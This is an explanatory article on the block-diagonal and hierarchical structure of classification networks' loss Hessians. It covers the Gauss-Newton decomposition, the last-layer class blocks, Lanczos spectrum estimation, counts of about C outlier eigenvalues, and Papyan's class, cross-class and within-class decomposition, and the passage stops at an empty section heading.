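# Block-diagonal and hierarchical structure of neural network Hessians in classification

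## What is a loss Hessian, and what are its class blocks?

The Hessian of a neural network's training loss is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the network's weights. It describes how the loss curves around the current weights, and researchers use it to design optimisers and to decide which weights can be removed. In classification networks, researchers have found that a few eigenvalues, about as many as there are classes, are much larger than the rest. They have also found that the parts of the matrix that couple the weights of different classes, or of different neurons, often have much smaller values than the parts within a single class or neuron.

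### From an input to a loss

A classifier with C classes takes an input, say a photograph, and passes it through a stack of layers. A fully connected layer multiplies what it receives by a matrix of weights. Every layer but the last then applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, most often the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero. What reaches the last layer is a list of d numbers, the feature vector h. The last layer holds one weight vector per class, w_1 to w_C, and its outputs are the C logits:

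z_i = w_i · h

(Many layers also add a constant, the bias, to each output. Appending a 1 to h turns the bias into one more weight, so the formulas below cover it.) The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one, and one can read these as the probabilities the network assigns to the classes:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_C))

A loss measures how wrong the network's output is. The cross-entropy loss is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives the true class y. It is 0.36 if that probability is 0.7, and 2.3 if it is 0.1. The squared loss (MSE) uses the squared distance between the logits, with no softmax applied, and the one-hot label, a vector with a 1 in place y and 0 everywhere else. The formulas here include a factor of one half in the squared loss, which some papers omit. This factor rescales the whole Hessian, so it doesn't affect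 comparisons between its parts. The training loss L is the average of the chosen loss over the N training examples.

### Curvature along a direction

Collect all P weights of the network into one long vector θ. The Hessian H is then a P × P table, and the entry in row a and column b is the second derivative of L with respect to weights a and b. Move a small distance t from θ along a direction v of length one, and the loss changes like this:

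L(θ + t v) ≈ L(θ) + t (∇L · v) + ½ t² (v · Hv)

The last term contains the curvature along v. Multiplying an eigenvector of H by H only rescales it, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue, so the eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along that eigenvector. If the eigenvalue is large and positive, the loss curves sharply upwards in that direction. If it is near zero, the loss barely curves, and if it is negative, the loss curves downwards. H is symmetric, so it has P eigenvectors at right angles to one another, and they and their eigenvalues describe the curvature completely.

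Rotating the axes used to describe the weights changes the Hessian's entries but not its eigenvalues. For example, the loss ½(100a² + b²), with weights a and b, has a Hessian with 100 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the Hessian has 50.5 in both diagonal entries and 49.5 (up to sign) in both off-diagonal entries, but its eigenvalues are still 100 and 1. Any claim about which parts of a Hessian are small therefore depends on using the network's own weights as coordinates.

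### Blocks within blocks

Grouping a network's weights divides its Hessian into rectangular blocks. The coarsest grouping is by layer. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) shows the Hessian of a toy network with three fully connected layers and widths 5, 4, 4 and 3. Each layer's weights and biases form separate groups, six in all, so the 59 × 59 Hessian divides into a 6 × 6 grid of blocks. A block that pairs the weights of two different layers is a cross-layer block. The diagonal blocks pair parameters from the same layer.

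Each of these diagonal layer blocks splits further by neuron. A neuron in a fully connected layer has its own incoming weights, which form one row of the layer's weight matrix, so a hidden layer with m neurons gives an m × m grid of neuron blocks. In the last layer the output neurons are the classes, so the same split gives a C × C grid of class blocks, each of size d × d. Class block (i, j) holds the second derivatives with respect to one weight from w_i and one from w_j. It is a diagonal block when i = j and an off-diagonal block otherwise. A block-diagonal matrix has zeros in all its off-diagonal blocks, but its diagonal blocks can be full.

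Layers can fill very different shares of the Hessian, which affects what a picture of it shows. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks*, plot the Hessian of a network with one hidden layer of 8 neurons on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour images in 100 classes. Each image has 3,072 numbers, so the hidden layer has 24,576 weights and the last layer has 800. The hidden layer's block covers about 94 per cent of the matrix, the cross-layer blocks 6 per cent, and all 10,000 class blocks together 0.1 per cent. For a second experiment, they chose 500 inputs and 500 classes, which gives both layers 4,000 weights and makes the cross-layer part visible.

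### Splitting the Hessian into G and E

The loss depends on the weights in two stages: the weights determine the logits, and the logits determine the loss. Write f_c(θ) for logit c as a function of the weights and ℓ for the loss on one example. The chain rule gives the first derivative:

∂ℓ/∂θ_a = Σ_c (∂ℓ/∂z_c) (∂f_c/∂θ_a)

Both factors change when the weights change, so differentiating again by the product rule leaves two terms:

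∂²ℓ/∂θ_a∂θ_b = Σ_c Σ_c′ (∂f_c/∂θ_a) (∂²ℓ/∂z_c∂z_c′) (∂f_c′/∂θ_b) + Σ_c (∂ℓ/∂z_c) (∂²f_c/∂θ_a∂θ_b)

Averaging over the training examples turns the double sum into the Gauss-Newton matrix G and the single sum into the residual term E, so H = G + E. G is the average of Jᵀ A J, where J is the C × P matrix of first derivatives of the logits with respect to the parameters and A is the C × C matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits. Papyan (2020), in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, uses this decomposition and calls G the Fisher information matrix, which equals the Gauss-Newton matrix for these two losses. Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann (2021), in *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps*, call G the outer-product Hessian and E the functional Hessian.

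G is the Hessian of the loss when the network is replaced by its linear approximation at the current weights, so it captures the curvature of the loss. E captures the curvature of the network, weighting each logit's curvature by the derivative of the loss with respect to that logit. For class c, this derivative is p_c minus the label's entry for cross-entropy, and z_c minus the label's entry for squared loss.

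Both losses are convex in the logits, so v · Gv is never negative, and any negative eigenvalue of H must come from E. This argument requires the split between network and loss to be at the logits. The split could also come after the softmax, but *Krylov Subspace Descent for Deep Learning* (2011) recommends counting the softmax as part of the loss, because G is then closer to the true Hessian and has no negative eigenvalues.

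When a network fits its training data, the slopes that weight E go to zero. For the squared loss, E can then be dropped, because A is the identity matrix whatever the network outputs and G keeps its size. For cross-entropy, dropping E needs more justification. If the true class has probability 1 − ε, the slope and the entries of A are both of order ε, so E and G shrink together, and a perfect fit does not by itself determine which shrinks faster.

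At least in the simplest architectures, E appears only in the cross-layer blocks. When every layer but one of a fully connected ReLU network is held fixed, the logits are a piecewise linear function of the remaining layer's weights, so away from the kinks their second derivatives in those weights are zero. The diagonal layer blocks, including the neuron blocks and the class blocks, therefore come from G alone. E is also zero in the diagonal layer blocks in the formulas of Singh and colleagues for networks without any nonlinearity.

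### The curvature of the softmax

For the squared loss, A is the identity. For cross-entropy it takes a few lines. Writing out the softmax gives

−log p_y = −z_y + log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_C))

and differentiating with respect to z_i gives p_i, minus 1 if i is the true class. The label enters only through that constant, so it disappears at the next derivative, and the curvature depends on the network's probabilities alone. Differentiating p_i once more gives p_i(1 − p_i) with respect to its own logit z_i, and −p_i p_j with respect to another logit z_j. In matrix notation:

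A = diag(p) − p pᵀ

Here diag(p) is the matrix with p_1 to p_C on its diagonal, and p pᵀ is the table of all products p_i p_j. Suppose a network with three classes outputs p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Then A is:

| | z_1 | z_2 | z_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| z_1 | 0.21 | −0.14 | −0.07 |
| z_2 | −0.14 | 0.16 | −0.02 |
| z_3 | −0.07 | −0.02 | 0.09 |

Every row of A sums to zero for any p. Raising all logits by the same amount leaves the softmax unchanged, so there is no curvature in that direction and one eigenvalue of A is always zero. In this example, the other two are about 0.33 and 0.13. Because each row sums to zero, its off-diagonal entries add up in magnitude to the diagonal entry, however small each of them is.

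### The class blocks of the last layer

The weight vector w_i affects logit i and no other, and the derivative of z_i with respect to w_i is h. For one example, the second derivative of the loss with respect to w_i and w_j is therefore the number A_ij times h hᵀ, the d × d table of all products of two features. Averaging over the training set gives the class blocks for cross-entropy:

H_ii = average of p_i(1 − p_i) h hᵀ

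H_ij = average of −p_i p_j h hᵀ, for i ≠ j

The logits are linear in the last layer's weights, so E is zero in this part of the matrix and the formulas are exact throughout training. Dong and colleagues start their analysis from these formulas. With the squared loss, every diagonal class block is the unweighted average of h hᵀ and every off-diagonal class block is zero.

For example, suppose an input has predicted class probabilities p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and two features, h = (1, 2). Then h hᵀ has rows (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the last-layer Hessian for this input is a 6 × 6 matrix. In the table, w_1,2 means the second weight of class 1.

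| | w_1,1 | w_1,2 | w_2,1 | w_2,2 | w_3,1 | w_3,2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w_1,1 | 0.21 | 0.42 | −0.14 | −0.28 | −0.07 | −0.14 |
| w_1,2 | 0.42 | 0.84 | −0.28 | −0.56 | −0.14 | −0.28 |
| w_2,1 | −0.14 | −0.28 | 0.16 | 0.32 | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| w_2,2 | −0.28 | −0.56 | 0.32 | 0.64 | −0.04 | −0.08 |
| w_3,1 | −0.07 | −0.14 | −0.02 | −0.04 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| w_3,2 | −0.14 | −0.28 | −0.04 | −0.08 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

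Each 2 × 2 block is one entry of A times h hᵀ. A matrix built this way, with every entry of one matrix multiplying a full copy of another, is called a Kronecker product and written with the symbol ⊗, so the matrix above is A ⊗ h hᵀ. The eigenvalues of a Kronecker product are all the products of an eigenvalue of one factor with an eigenvalue of the other. The eigenvalues of h hᵀ are 5 and 0, so the 6 × 6 matrix has two nonzero eigenvalues, about 1.67 and 0.63.

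Dangel and colleagues warn that the order of the factors depends on how one lists the weights. Listing them feature by feature instead of class by class gives h hᵀ ⊗ A, which has the same entries in different positions, so the class blocks no longer appear as solid squares.

Over a whole training set, the last-layer Hessian is the average of one Kronecker product per example. *DyKAF* (2025), a paper on a related optimiser, also derives this. The average is generally not itself a Kronecker product, because the probabilities and features vary together across examples. With the squared loss, the first factor is the identity for every example, so the average is a single Kronecker product. With cross-entropy, getting a single product requires averaging the two factors separately, which is an approximation.

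### Two sizes of a matrix

We can measure the size of a block by its Frobenius norm or its operator norm. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The operator norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, and for a symmetric matrix it equals the largest absolute value of an eigenvalue. The matrix A of the example has Frobenius norm 0.36 and operator norm 0.33, which are close because one eigenvalue is much larger in absolute value than the others. The two norms can also differ greatly, as they do for the identity matrix of size 10,000, which has operator norm 1 and Frobenius norm 100.

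The block ratio is the Frobenius norm of an off-diagonal block divided by that of a diagonal block. For the single example above, the factor h hᵀ cancels, so the ratio depends only on A. The block that pairs classes 1 and 2 has a ratio of 0.14/0.21 ≈ 0.67 to the diagonal block of class 1 and 0.14/0.16 ≈ 0.88 to that of class 2. With three classes and these probabilities, the matrix is not nearly block-diagonal.

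### Measuring a matrix too large to store

VGG11, an image network that Papyan studied, has 28 million weights. Its Hessian has 784 trillion entries and would fill more than 3,000 terabytes in single precision. But software can multiply this matrix by a vector without storing the matrix. The gradient ∇L has only one entry per weight. Its inner product with a fixed vector v is a single number, and differentiating that number with respect to the weights gives Hv. This is Pearlmutter's trick, which he published in 1994.

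For language models spread over many processors, Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, use a cruder method to approximate the Hessian-vector product Hv. They subtract the gradient at θ − εv from the gradient at θ + εv and divide by 2ε, which takes about two ordinary gradient passes. The result depends strongly on ε. On a language model with 160 million weights, isolated large eigenvalues appeared for ε between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. The spectrum looked like that of a random matrix at 10⁻⁵, where rounding errors dominated, and at 10⁻², where the step was too coarse.

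The Lanczos method uses such products to estimate the eigenvalues of H. It starts from a random vector q_1 of length one and multiplies it by H. It removes the component along q_1 from the product and rescales the rest to length one to get q_2. Then it multiplies q_2 by H, removes the components along q_2 and q_1, rescales, and continues for m steps. The coefficients from these steps form an m × m matrix T, with non-zero entries only on the diagonal and right next to it, so its eigenvalues are quick to compute. They approximate the eigenvalues of H, first and most accurately at the two ends of the spectrum.

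To estimate the whole distribution of Hessian eigenvalues, one weights each eigenvalue of T by the squared first entry of its eigenvector and averages over several random starts. In *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019) used 90 steps and replaced each eigenvalue of T with a bell curve about 0.003 wide. They checked the method on a network with 15,910 weights, small enough for an exact computation. The estimated and exact curves each enclose an area of one, and the area between them was 0.0012.

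Ninety steps give only ninety points, while the matrix may have millions of eigenvalues, so the many eigenvalues near zero, called the bulk, appear as a smooth shape rather than individually. In *Analysis of stochastic Lanczos quadrature for spectrum approximation*, Chen, Trogdon and Ubaru (2021) proved a bound on the error of this estimate. With enough random starts, k steps give a distribution within roughly 12/k of the true one. This distance is the average amount the eigenvalues would have to shift to match, as a fraction of the spectrum's full width. For 90 steps the bound is 13 per cent of the width. This is a worst case, and the error is often much smaller for real spectra. But the full width extends to the largest eigenvalue, so an error that is small relative to it can still blur everything inside a narrow bulk.

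The outliers, meaning eigenvalues clearly separate from the bulk, are easier to locate but hard to count. *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023) points out that m steps cannot approximate all of the m largest eigenvalues well, since some of the m points have to cover the rest of the spectrum. Two outliers close together can appear as one. Rounding errors can also add false outliers, because the vectors q_1, q_2, ... slowly stop being perpendicular and the method then finds the same eigenvalue again, producing a "ghost" copy. Making each new vector perpendicular to all earlier ones prevents this but requires storing them all. The points' weights don't help with the count either. A random starting vector has a squared overlap of only about 1/P with any one eigenvector, as *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) notes, so in a network with ten million parameters a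 single outlier accounts for about a ten-millionth of the distribution.

One remedy is to compute the C largest eigenvalues separately, by a slower method, and then run Lanczos on the matrix with them removed. *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018) did this for an image network, which located the outliers precisely and showed the bulk more clearly. The computation required grows with the square of C, so the method is impractical when C is very large. Language models are also classifiers, since they pick the next token from a vocabulary, and C reaches 128,000 in many recent ones. When Granziol and Juarev estimated the spectrum of a language model with 120 billion weights, they could run only ten Lanczos steps, without re-orthogonalising. The resulting ten points can show how far the spectrum extends, but not whether it has twenty outliers or 128,000.

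Measuring a class block is easier than counting outlier eigenvalues. To estimate the size of block (i, j), we fill a vector with random numbers in the positions of w_j and zeros elsewhere, multiply it by H, and keep only the entries for w_i. The result is the block times the random numbers. If these are independent with mean zero and variance one, the squared length of the result equals, on average, the squared Frobenius norm of the block. Small networks don't need this method because we can store the complete last-layer Hessian. A last layer with 10 classes and 512 features has 5,120 weights, and its Hessian takes up about 100 megabytes.

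## How many large eigenvalues do trained classifiers have?

Most measurements on trained image classifiers find about C outlier eigenvalues, where C is the number of classes. Researchers found this rule in networks small enough for them to compute every eigenvalue. For large networks they can only estimate the spectrum, so the count is less certain.

### Networks with up to a few thousand weights

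Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, trained networks with 18 to 434 weights on two classes of points in the plane. Each class came from a round Gaussian cloud, centred at (1, 1) or (−1, −1). They found two isolated eigenvalues, and larger networks only added eigenvalues at or near zero. The isolated eigenvalues also appeared with the squared loss instead of cross-entropy. When they widened the clouds until the classes overlapped, the top two eigenvalues grew by more than they varied across 5,000 random starting points. The difficulty of the data therefore affects the size of the isolated eigenvalues, even when their number stays the same.

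A year later, Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, varied the number of classes. Their networks had 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 30 neurons, and between 4,022 and 5,510 weights. The data were 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 Gaussian clusters, with one class per cluster. They wrote that the number of large eigenvalues matched the number of classes exactly, but their appendix gives a less tidy picture. There they counted outliers in three ways: by cutting the ordered list of eigenvalues at the largest gap, by cutting it at the largest ratio between neighbours, and by choosing a threshold at the "elbow" of the plot. These are the counts for ReLU networks trained with gradient descent:

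| Classes | Largest gap | Largest ratio | Elbow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| 10 | 11 | 12 | 10 |
| 20 | 4 | 21 | 21 |
| 50 | 50 | 51 | 49 |

Across their 15 ReLU runs, the elbow count is within one of C in 13 cases, the gap count in 11 and the ratio count in 7. However, they set the elbow threshold separately for different groups of runs, so their expectations could have influenced the cutoff. When they replace ReLU with tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, the number of outliers is no longer close to C. For 20 clusters, the gap and ratio methods count 3 and 4 outliers. These experiments support a count of about C for ReLU networks, but not exactly C.

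Sagun and colleagues also trained networks with 10 to 70 hidden neurons on 1,000 images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in ten classes. The large eigenvalues kept the same shape at every width. They trained a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, with batches of 10 and 512 images. The number of outliers was the same for both batch sizes, but the outliers were larger with batches of 512.

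### Networks with millions of weights

In *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, Papyan tested whether results from networks with a few thousand weights carry over to practical ones. The Hessian of VGG11, which has 28 million weights, had a bulk of eigenvalues and separate outliers on several image datasets, for both the training and the test loss. Papyan wrote that the number of outliers is "arguably" the number of classes, C. The hedge is reasonable because the method computes the top C eigenvalues separately, so it shows C individual points however many outliers there are. The reader has to judge whether a gap separates all C points from the bulk.

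Papyan also looked at which part of the Hessian produces the outliers, using VGG11 on MNIST. The Gauss-Newton matrix G has outliers at nearly the same positions as the full Hessian, while the residual term E has none. But E accounts for most of the bulk and was never negligible next to G.

Ghorbani and colleagues tracked the Hessian spectrum throughout training, on networks with between 460,000 and more than ten million weights. They used CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet, which contains over a million photographs. At the start of training, large negative eigenvalues dominate the spectrum. These disappear within the first 1 per cent of training steps, and large isolated positive eigenvalues soon appear.

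But this happens only in networks without batch normalisation, a common component that rescales a layer's values using their mean and spread over the current batch of examples. With batch normalisation, the outliers are almost absent. When Ghorbani and colleagues changed only how the network computes those means and spreads, the outliers came back and training slowed dramatically. So the number of classes can't determine the number of clearly separate eigenvalues by itself, even for networks trained on the same data.

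### A 2026 count on ResNet-50

Vigna and Bontemps (2026), in *Hessian Surgery*, measured ten Hessian eigenvalues of ResNet-50, an image network with 23.6 million weights, after pretraining it on ImageNet and fine-tuning it on CIFAR-10. The largest was 828.6, the eighth was 20.5, the ninth was about 0, and the tenth was −1.1. The median eigenvalue in the bulk was 0.0134, so eight of the ten are clear outliers. They treat the ninth as borderline and the tenth as noise, and summarise the result as C − 1 = 9 outliers.

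The measurement is noisy. It comes from a single run of ten Lanczos steps, using the Hessian on 128 images rather than on the whole training set. The top eigenvalue was 828.6 in this run and about 556 in another. The average angle between the space spanned by the top nine directions and the same space computed from 512 images was 24 degrees with 128 images and 14 degrees with 256.

Apart from rounding errors, the k-th largest Lanczos point can't exceed the k-th largest eigenvalue, so given the eight large values, the Hessian on those 128 images has at least eight eigenvalues of 20.5 or more. The run gives no upper limit on the number of large eigenvalues, because some of its ten points have to represent the bulk. The ninth point could be near zero because the ninth eigenvalue is near zero, or because the method hadn't yet located that eigenvalue.

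Eight large outliers are also surprising because the standard ResNet-50 uses batch normalisation, which Ghorbani and colleagues found suppresses outliers. The two teams may have computed the normalisation statistics differently, which can bring outliers back.

Counting is much harder with 100 classes. Vigna and Bontemps expected 99 outliers on CIFAR-100, and finding them all in one run would have taken at least 100 Lanczos steps and about 9.4 gigabytes to store the vectors, more than their computer could hold. They instead found 15 eigenvectors at a time, removed those directions and repeated the search, running out of memory after 45. The largest eigenvalue was 442 in the first group, 84 in the second and 24 in the third. They also adjusted the weights between groups, so these three values don't come from exactly the same network. The eigenvalues fall steadily over the 45, but the experiment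 stops before the 99th, after which the rule predicts a drop.

### Language models

A language model's classes are the possible next tokens, so the class-count rule predicts an outlier for nearly every token in the vocabulary. In *HessFormer*, Granziol (2025) estimated the spectrum of a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek language model using ten Lanczos steps, which give ten points. On a sample of encyclopedia articles from WikiText, six points were negative, from −82,222 to −7,015, and three were positive, the largest being 21,408. The remaining point, at 0.01, carried nearly all the spectral weight. On news text, five points were negative, one was near zero and four were positive.

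In both cases nine points are far from zero, but there could be more than nine outliers, because ten steps give at most ten points and one of them is on the bulk. The weights also suggest that some points represent several eigenvalues. A single eigenvalue should have a weight of about one divided by the number of parameters, or 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ here. In the WikiText run, seven of the nine points have roughly this weight, but the points at −7,015 and 4,249 have weights 14 and 26 times as large.

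These language models also have large negative eigenvalues, which must come from E. At least some of their extreme eigenvalues therefore have a different origin from the outliers in Papyan's VGG11, which came from G, while E had none. The choice of text may explain part of this difference. Granziol also measured a 12-billion-weight model from the Pythia family, which was trained on a public dataset called the Pile. The negative eigenvalues disappeared with larger samples of the Pile, but large ones remained on a Wikipedia set that Granziol treats as outside the training data.

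The evidence on whether the outliers depend on sample size is mixed. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, Granziol found no outliers on random data, and on news text the number of outliers grew with the sample size. But when Granziol and Juarev used 30 times as much data on a Pythia model with 160 million weights, the spectrum barely changed.

Granziol and Juarev also estimated the spectrum of OpenAI's open model with 120 billion weights, using WikiText passages of 64 tokens. It too had very large negative eigenvalues. They interpret these as a sign that the model hasn't memorised the text, but call the plot only indicative because they don't know what data OpenAI trained it on.

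Ten Lanczos steps are too few to test a class-count rule on such a model. Each step adds one point to the estimated spectrum, so a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens would need more than 128,000 steps. At two bytes per number, one Lanczos vector for 120 billion weights takes 240 gigabytes, and 128,000 of them would take about 31 million gigabytes. If the vectors aren't stored, ghost eigenvalues (false copies of real ones) appear. Granziol found several within 25 steps on the 1.5-billion-weight model and therefore recommends fewer than 20 steps.

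Even with unlimited computing power, it isn't clear how many large eigenvalues to expect. Papyan's explanation assumes the same number of examples in every class, but tokens have very unequal frequencies, and many never occur in a small sample of text.

### C, C − 1, or one more

Some of the disagreement about the number comes from counting different things. Sagun and colleagues counted the eigenvalues of H above a visible gap, so their count depends on the cutoff. Papyan (2019), in *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum*, counted eigenvalues by their source. G is an average over examples and logits, so its terms fall into C² groups, one for each pair of a true class and a logit. These groups can produce up to C² outliers. C of these outliers are much larger than the rest, and Papyan approximated them using one average vector per class.

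In 2020 Papyan attributed the largest of those C eigenvalues to the average over all classes, and the other C − 1 to the differences between the class averages. So a count of C agrees with a count of C − 1 plus one larger eigenvalue. The remaining C(C − 1) eigenvalues form the mini-bulk.

The count C − 1 leaves out the eigenvalue from the overall average. Ghorbani and colleagues summarise Sagun's results as roughly C − 1, although Sagun's 2016 experiment with two classes found two outliers, not one. The best evidence for C − 1 comes from *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, in which Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) measured how well the space spanned by the top d eigenvectors persists during training on ten-class data. It persisted about equally well for every d up to 9, and less well from d = 10 onwards. They noted that the spectrum alone didn't show whether the right number was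 9 or 10.

Vigna and Bontemps also contradict Papyan on the size of the eigenvalue from the overall average. They cite Papyan's theory but take this eigenvalue to be the smallest of the C, possibly as small as the bulk, and match it to their ninth value, which is near zero. In Papyan's 2020 account, it is the largest. Papyan assigned the top outlier to the overall average by subtracting the corresponding term from G and seeing which eigenvalue disappeared. Vigna and Bontemps relied on their reading of ten noisy values, so Papyan's assignment has better support.

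### Do networks learn along the outlier directions?

Gur-Ari and colleagues also found that the gradient comes to lie mostly in the space spanned by the top C eigenvectors. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples, and then measured the gradient and the Hessian on the whole training set. They split the gradient g into the part inside the top-C space and the part outside it, and computed the share of the squared length of g that lies inside:

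f_top = ‖g_top‖² / ‖g‖²

They did this for a fully connected network on MNIST, and for a small convolutional network and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In all three, f_top started small and soon rose close to 1. The top-C space changed little after about the first hundred steps, although individual eigenvectors sometimes rotated quickly within it. The space spanned by the next ten eigenvectors changed much faster.

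For a wider set of networks, they used a measure that takes less computation, the cosine between the gradient g and Hg. They calculated that this cosine would be about 0.87 for a random vector in the top space and close to zero for a random vector in the full weight space. For the gradient, it was between 0.86 and 0.99 across nine set-ups, which included random labels, the Adam optimiser and a regression task without classes.

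From this, Gur-Ari and colleagues suggested that learning may happen mostly within the top space. For a small step with learning rate η, the loss falls by about η‖g‖², so keeping only g_top should reduce it by nearly as much. They stated the condition for this argument, which is that the loss is close to linear over the length of a step. But the outliers are the directions in which the loss curves most, so this is where the approximation is worst. Including curvature, a step changes the loss along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ_i by about

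−η g_i² (1 − ηλ_i / 2)

where g_i is the component of the gradient along that eigenvector. With η = 0.1 and λ_i = 20, the bracket is zero. The step jumps across the valley to a point at the same height on the other side, and the loss doesn't fall at all. If 95 per cent of the squared gradient lies along such directions and 5 per cent lies along flat ones, all the progress comes from the 5 per cent.

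According to *DOME* (2025), Song, Ahn and Yun tested this suggestion in 2024 by removing the outlier component from the gradient during training. This removed a large share of the gradient's squared length but had little effect on training speed or final accuracy. They also found that the alignment appears when batches are small relative to the dataset, which fits the earlier measurements, since Gur-Ari and colleagues mostly used batches of 64 images. The random choice of examples makes the weights jitter, and in a steep valley even a small displacement produces a large gradient that pushes them back towards the floor.

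Later experiments agree with Song, Ahn and Yun's results. In *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025), networks trained normally at first and then continued with only one part of each update. The training loss stopped falling when they used only the part in the top space, but followed the same course as ordinary SGD when they used only the part in the bulk. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) reports the same result when several machines train separate copies of a network and regularly average them, although the bulk-only version sometimes converged slightly faster. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026) analyzes mathematically how the effect depends on the step size. When the gap between the outliers and the bulk is large, steps along the outliers can raise the loss while steps in the bulk lower it, even though the gradient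 lies mostly along the outliers.

The outlier directions still matter for stability. In the 2025 experiments, training only in the bulk from the start often diverged at larger learning rates, perhaps because no updates then moved the weights back down the steep directions of the loss.

In Vigna and Bontemps's experiments on ResNet-50, the effect of moving through the bulk depended on the direction. They first took 20 steps of length 0.1 in a random direction orthogonal to the top nine eigenvectors. The loss fell from 0.5295 to 0.5293, and the accuracy on each class changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. They concluded that the information separating the classes lies in nine directions. But a random direction in a space of 23.6 million dimensions is almost orthogonal to any nine given directions, so this test provides little evidence about the outliers in particular. When they instead trained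 for 15 epochs using the bulk part of the gradient, overall accuracy rose by 0.4 points, and accuracy on cats fell by 5.1 points. They recomputed the outlier directions only once per epoch, so some of this movement may have been along the outliers.

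## Why do the large eigenvalues come in levels?

In two papers from 2019 and 2020, Papyan argues that the terms of the Gauss-Newton matrix G form nested groups, and that the large outliers, the mini-bulk and the bulk come from different levels of this grouping. The grouping is exact algebra, but the match between its parts and the levels of the spectrum is based on measurements.

### Gradients for labels an example doesn't have

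Take example i from class c, with softmax probabilities p. Its gradient is Jᵀ(p − e_c), where J holds the first derivatives of its logits and e_c is the one-hot label. Papyan also considers the gradient the same example would give if its label were c′:

g(i, c, c′) = Jᵀ(p − e_c′)

An example's extended gradients are its loss gradients computed with each possible label. With ten classes, a photograph of a cat has one ordinary gradient, for its true label "cat", and nine hypothetical ones, for "dog", "truck" and the other labels.

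The curvature of the softmax is a weighted sum over the same differences p − e_c′:

A = diag(p) − p pᵀ = Σ_c′ p_c′ (p − e_c′)(p − e_c′)ᵀ

Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms this. For p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the top-left entry is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.2 × 0.7² + 0.1 × 0.7² = 0.21, the same value as before. Multiplying by Jᵀ and J and averaging over the N training examples gives

G = Σ_i,c,c′ w(i, c, c′) g(i, c, c′) g(i, c, c′)ᵀ, with w(i, c, c′) = p_c′ / N

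The weights add up to one. A hypothetical label therefore counts in proportion to the probability the network gives it.

G is a second moment, meaning an average of products from which nobody has subtracted the mean. In the 2019 paper, Papyan identified this as the source of the outliers. The second moment of a set of numbers equals the square of their mean plus their variance. For 9, 10 and 11 it is 100.7, and the mean accounts for 100 of that. In the same way, if the extended gradients form clusters far from zero, the cluster means give G a few large eigenvalues and the scatter around them gives it many small ones. (The 2019 paper multiplies each vector by the square root of its probability instead of using weights. The formulas here follow the 2020 version.)

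### Splitting off the averages

First group the terms that share both c and c′, for example all photographs of cats scored as dogs. Call the total weight of the group w(c, c′) and its weighted mean g(c, c′), the cross-class mean. Applying the rule for second moments to each group gives

G = Σ_c,c′ w(c, c′) g(c, c′) g(c, c′)ᵀ + G_within

where G_within collects the scatter of individual examples around their group's mean. Next, for each class c, take the C − 1 cross-class means with c′ ≠ c. Call their total weight w(c) and their weighted mean g(c), the class mean, and apply the rule again:

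G = G_class + G_cross + G_within + G_own

G_class = Σ_c w(c) g(c) g(c)ᵀ

G_cross = Σ_c Σ_c′≠c w(c, c′) [g(c, c′) − g(c)] [g(c, c′) − g(c)]ᵀ

G_own = Σ_c w(c, c) g(c, c) g(c, c)ᵀ

(In the 2020 paper, the formula for a single class's share of G_cross subtracts g(c′) instead of g(c), but the identity holds only with g(c).)

Papyan attributes the C outliers to G_class, the mini-bulk to G_cross and the bulk of G to G_within. G_own contains the ordinary gradients, averaged within each class. Papyan argues that this component is negligible because these averages are close to zero once training has converged.

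For any one example, the extended gradients weighted by p add up to zero, because Σ_c′ p_c′ (p − e_c′) = p − p = 0. Summing over a class gives w(c, c) g(c, c) = −w(c) g(c), so the class mean points in the opposite direction to the p_c-weighted average of the class's ordinary gradients. *Understanding the Subspace Stabilization of the Hessian and Gradient Covariance Matrix* (Liao and Kyrillidis, 2026) proves an equivalent result. G_own is therefore G_class with each term multiplied by w(c)/w(c, c), the probability on wrong classes divided by the probability on the right one. If the network puts 95 per cent on the right class on average, G_own adds about 5 per cent to each term of G_class. Even before convergence, G_own can't create outliers in new directions.

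This also helps explain why Gur-Ari and colleagues found that the training gradient lies mostly in the space spanned by the top C eigenvectors. The training gradient is the average of the ordinary gradients over all classes, and the class averages of these gradients lie along the directions of G_class, up to the weighting by p_c.

G_class has at most C directions. For each class, G_cross has C − 1 deviations whose weighted sum is zero, so they span at most C − 2 directions. Across all C classes, G_cross therefore has at most C(C − 2) directions, or 80 for ten classes. Papyan often rounds this to C(C − 1) or C².

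### Why the class part should be largest

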